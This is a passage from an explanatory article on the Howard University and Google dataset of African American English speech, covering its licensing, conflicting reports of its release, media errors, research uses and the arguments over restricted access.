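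Participants knew that they were speaking into a phone for a study of speech technology. Many may have spent years adjusting their voices for such devices, and some may still have done so here out of habit. Others may have used more slang or a stronger accent than they normally would, because the recordings followed an event that celebrates Black speech and the questions referred to Black culture.

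The variety Green heard in the answers suggests that the prompts worked at least in part, but he is on the team and has not published a measurement. Researchers could test this by recording some of the same people talking with friends and comparing how often they use AAE features in each setting. They could also compare each person's answers from the first and last few days of the three weeks, since AAE features should become more frequent if people relaxed with practice.

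## Who may use the dataset, and how its release was reported

### Ownership and access

Howard owns the dataset, controls its licensing and keeps it on campus servers. In the launch announcement, Heldreth wrote that Google would obtain a license to use the data commercially. Howard confirmed in its June 2025 release statement that Google can use the recordings to improve its products. Apart from Google, only researchers and institutions at HBCUs get access at first. Howard will consider others later and intends to favor those whose work fits its values of inclusivity, empowerment and community-driven research.

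HBCU researchers must apply for access to the recordings for specific projects, according to Washingtonian. Williams told WTOP that she wanted HBCUs to have the dataset first so they could improve any language models they were working on. Howard had not announced a date for licensing it to more companies. By August 2025, Howard was discussing guidelines with large companies, and Washington told The Hilltop that licensing could raise money and add safeguards.

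The launch announcement suggested broader initial access. In it, Heldreth wrote that Howard would be able to share the dataset with "those looking to improve speech technology", and she did not mention that HBCUs would get access first.

### The guidelines and the planned consortium

In her October 2023 interview with NPR, Washington said that Google had agreed not to seek out the people who provided their voices, and that any other technology company using the dataset could not "further marginalize" them.

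The rule for Google covers a specific act, such as matching a recording to the voice on a customer's account, but the one for other companies is vaguer. It might forbid software that screens job applicants by accent, but Washington did not say what it would forbid. Howard would also need a way to detect violations. Google has to process the audio to train its software, and Howard cannot easily observe what happens on a company's own computers. The license could require inspections or penalties, but the partners have not made its terms public.

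The guidelines were still in development two years later. Howard University reported that Williams stressed the importance of "creating and enforcing Dataset Fair Use Guidelines" at a symposium in April 2025. Late that year, Washington said that other HBCUs were excited about developing fair usage guidelines. The public accounts do not include a full text of the guidelines, so it is unclear whether participants can withdraw their recordings, or what Google would then have to do with a model it had already trained on them.

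Washington also wants a group of HBCUs to look after the data. The Hilltop's *Google and Howard pair up to tackle racial disparities in automated speech* (2023) reported that the team planned a consortium to protect the recordings. In late 2025, Howard University still described the consortium as future work and said its members would study how best to preserve, safeguard and use the data. A consortium could give other HBCUs a say in who gets access, which Howard decides alone for now.

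### Conflicting accounts of the release

Public accounts of who could use the dataset changed several times during 2025.

| Date | Source | Who could use the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Howard University, symposium article | The public, from that month |
| 24 June 2025 | Howard University, release statement | HBCUs first, and Google for its products |
| June 2025 | WTOP | HBCUs first, companies later |
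| August 2025 | Washingtonian | Google, and HBCUs that apply for specific projects |
| 25 August 2025 | The Hilltop | Only Google was using it |
| Fall 2025 | Flannery | Researchers at HBCUs |

The April article is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. It said the dataset would be "publicly available this month", but the release came more than two months after the symposium and was not open to the public. Howard may have changed its plans. More likely, the writer used "publicly available" loosely to mean "released", since the same article mentions fair use guidelines, which would be hard to enforce on recordings that anyone could download.

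The June statement, dated 24 June 2025 in a copy on the news website myMotherLode, could also mislead a hurried reader. Its opening describes data that AI developers can use, but the restriction to HBCUs appears only near the end. At the time of release, only developers at Google and at HBCUs could in practice use the data.

When The Hilltop reported that only Google was using the data, it probably meant that Google was the only company using it. The remark appears in a discussion of licenses for companies, and the same article mentions research on fake voices. The report also does not contradict Washingtonian, because HBCU researchers could have had permission to apply without having started work.

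Black Enterprise, a magazine for Black professionals, covered the subject again on 16 October 2026 in Hill (2026), *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*. The article's published summary says the partners are improving speech recognition with a dataset of African American speech, and does not mention new access terms or an error rate.

### Errors in the retelling

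The partners announced the project in September 2023, after they started collecting speech that summer, but several outlets presented it as new in 2025. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition* reported that the partners had developed the initiative "this summer". AURN News' *Can This Howard and Google Project Make AI Less Biased?* called it "a new project". Howard's 2025 statement does not mention the earlier launch, which may explain the mistake. Readers could easily conclude that it was too soon to ask for results, although the partners had been working for about two years.

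Another mistake is the statement in *Howard And Google Release New Dataset To Help AI Understand African American English* (Katsha, 2025) that researchers "spent 600 hours collecting data". The 600 hours are the length of the recorded speech, as the article's opening paragraph correctly states. Howard's phrase "collected 600 hours of data" is easy to misread in this way.

The San Antonio Observer's *HBCU-Led Project Aims to Fix AI Bias Against Black Speech* described "recording sessions" in cities across the country, but the events were for discussion and recruitment. Participants made their recordings by phone over the following three weeks. The difference matters when judging the data, because people would probably be more guarded at an organized session than when answering a question at home. The newspaper also put the heading "Shared Ownership and Access" above a sentence stating that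 Howard has full ownership.

Outlets also quote Williams differently. In Howard's statement, she says she wanted the events to be "a safe and trusted space" where people could ask uncomfortable questions about privacy. Black Enterprise's *Howard University Teams Up With Google To Help AI Better Understand Black Voices* and HBCU Gameday's *HBCU Teams Up with Google to Help AI Understand Black Voices* (2025) shorten this quotation and add, "It's not just about data. It's about voice, identity, and accountability." The San Antonio Observer prints a third version, about recognizing voices accurately and respectfully. Williams may have said all of this, but the added words are not in Howard's statement. The Black Enterprise article also leaves out the restriction to HBCUs.

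Washingtonian made a subtler error when it reported "a 22 percent gap for Apple" from the 2020 study of commercial systems. The gap was 22 percentage points, between error rates of 45% for Black speakers and 23% for white speakers. The rate for Black speakers was therefore almost twice as high, and a reader who took the 22% as a relative difference would greatly underestimate the gap.

### Known uses

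Google is the only company known to use the dataset. Neither partner has named a product that Google has trained on it. Garg and colleagues reported an improvement on AAE in September 2023, but it came from other recordings, so it is not evidence about the Howard dataset.

Washington told The Hilltop that researchers were also using the recordings to study audio deepfakes, or artificial imitations of a person's voice. The aim is to protect people by telling real voices from fake ones. Detection software needs examples of real speech, and a program trained on little AAE might mistake a genuine speaker for a fake. Recordings of AAE could reduce that risk. The newspaper did not name the researchers or report any results.

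A Howard study may use part of the dataset. In *Evaluating and Improving Commercial ASR Performance on African American Vernacular English*, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026) describe more than 200 hours of transcribed AAE in question-and-response form. They are testing OpenAI's Whisper, Amazon Transcribe and Deepgram, another commercial system. A Howard laboratory page, *Improving speech recognition technology for AAVE (African American Vernacular English) speakers*, almost certainly describes the same study. It gives the same number of hours and a start date of 2024.

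Neither document names Project Elevate Black Voices. A link is still likely because the format matches the project's recordings, Washington is a co-author, and Aryal also co-wrote the project's case study. The 200 hours could be a third of the dataset, perhaps the part that was ready when the study began. But there is some evidence that the 200 hours are a separate collection. According to the abstract, the researchers curated and transcribed the speech themselves, whereas Washingtonian reported that a Black-owned company had transcribed the project's recordings.

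### No published error rate before and after training

Neither Google nor Howard has published word error rates for the same system before and after training on the dataset. Public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the recordings have made speech recognition more accurate for Black users, or by how much.

Akomoize and colleagues report that several commercial systems had higher error rates on their AAE recordings than on general benchmarks, and that fine-tuning was lowering the word error rate. But they give no figures, call the findings preliminary and describe the fine-tuning as unfinished. Their recordings may also differ from those in the published benchmarks in sound quality as well as dialect, which weakens the comparison, as it did in the 2020 study.

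The researchers divided their recordings into a training set to adjust the model, a validation set to choose between versions, and a test set to measure the result. Each speaker in the Howard dataset recorded many answers, so the same person's recordings could easily end up in both the training and test sets. The model would then have been trained on that person's voice, and its WER would fall by more than it would for a new speaker. Putting each speaker in only one set avoids this, but the abstract does not specify whether the researchers did so.

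They also plan to use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that scores vary equally in both groups, and the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether scores follow a bell curve. Error rates on short answers often do not, because one mistake in a five-word answer produces a WER of 20%, while many other answers have no errors.

A convincing result would also need a test on different material, because Li and colleagues' fine-tuned Whisper did not improve on every kind of recording. A model trained on the Howard recordings could be tested on CORAAL to help show whether the benefit extends beyond short phone answers, and on mainstream English to show whether it becomes less accurate for other users.

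### The case for restricted access

Voice recordings can identify the speakers even after their names are removed, and people cannot change their voices as they would a leaked password. The participants also talked about family customs and daily life, so their answers could help identify them. Once Howard had put the audio online, it could not recall the copies. Someone with bad intentions could use them to imitate a participant, which is the harm that the deepfake research is meant to prevent.

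The other main argument is historical. From 1932 to 1972, for example, the US Public Health Service studied syphilis by leaving hundreds of Black men with the disease untreated in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. After abuses like this, researchers' promises to behave well may not be enough. Heldreth told The Hilltop in 2023 that Black people should own the data, and that it "shouldn't be owned by a conglomerate or by Google". Because Howard owns the data, a Black institution can refuse requests to use it.

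Howard owns the dataset, but the people recorded have no known vote on licenses or share in any income from them. Howard also has mixed incentives, since it would earn money from the companies it is supposed to keep in check. A consortium might help if it included universities that neither depend on the same deals nor share the income.

Three reader comments under The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's article show that Howard's role did not satisfy everyone. One reader suspected that the project would give Google cover for discrimination and asked how much it had cost, which is a fair question. Another compared the project to the federal collection of narratives by formerly enslaved people. Three comments cannot represent Black opinion, and one of them includes personal attacks on the researchers.

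### The costs of restricted access

Researchers outside HBCUs cannot check the dataset by counting how many speakers come from each state, listening for AAE features, or looking for mistakes in the transcripts. CORAAL, by contrast, is public, so Li and colleagues could use it to question the 2020 study's explanation of the racial gap. Before CORAAL's release, linguists kept almost all recordings of AAE in private collections.

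The rule also uses a researcher's employer as a stand-in for trustworthiness. A Black linguist who has studied AAE for decades at a non-HBCU university has to wait, while an HBCU researcher who is new to the subject can apply now. Howard says it is starting with HBCUs to make sure that research with the data serves marginalized communities, especially African American ones. Howard could also serve that aim by reviewing each proposed project, whoever employs the researcher.

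Google, which funded the project, can already use the data in its products, but competitors such as Apple cannot. If the recordings work as intended, Black people who use Google's products will benefit first, and those with an iPhone may have to wait for Apple to get a license. Google might not have funded the work without some advantage, but the delay fits poorly with the goal of improving speech technology for Black users in general.

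Howard could reduce these problems without giving the audio to more people. It could publish its transcription rules and the number of speakers by state, age and gender, provided the groups were large enough that individuals could not be identified. It could also run outside developers' software on a reserved set of recordings on campus and return only the error rates. This would allow independent comparisons between companies without the recordings leaving Howard. Howard has strong reasons to restrict the recordings, but they do not justify withholding this basic information.

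### Community control

In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on fairness in speech and language technology. They classified 31 as machine learning or language processing, 11 as research on how people use computers, and two as linguistics. They found a "critical gap" in research on governance, meaning who makes decisions about the technology and who answers for its effects. They argue that improving the software's accuracy is not enough and that the affected communities should have a say in those decisions. They place Washington's 2022 review among the works that focus on technical fixes.

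Project Elevate Black Voices goes further than that earlier work. In their 2025 review, Cunningham and colleagues identify five stages at which speech technology can harm AAE speakers: collecting data, transcribing and labeling it, training a model, evaluating it, and deploying it. Howard led the collection, arranged the transcription and decides who may train on the recordings, but Google controls the last three stages for its own products. The public terms do not require Google to report error rates for AAE speakers or to consult participants before it releases a product.

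A person who agreed in 2023 to help improve voice assistants may not have expected researchers to use the recording to study deepfakes in 2025. The consent form may have covered such uses, but its wording is not public. Asking participants for consent again before each new kind of use would give them more control, and the team can already contact them through its newsletter.

### What Howard and its students gain

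Howard University gains a research collection that no other university owns, possible licensing income, and influence over companies that want the recordings. The benefits for students are less certain. Chase Howard, the freshman who raised the question in The Hilltop, would judge the project by whether it helps Black students influence technology from inside the companies, as well as by the software's accuracy. He also thought students should press the partners to deliver something tangible.

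There are some early signs that students are benefiting. Graduate student Sabrina Bramwell worked on the project, and Akomoize, who is apparently also a student, is the first author of the study of commercial systems. This kind of research gives students experience that technology companies look for. But the partners have not announced a specific number of internships, a scholarship fund or a share of licensing income for students, any of which would be a more direct answer to the freshman's question.
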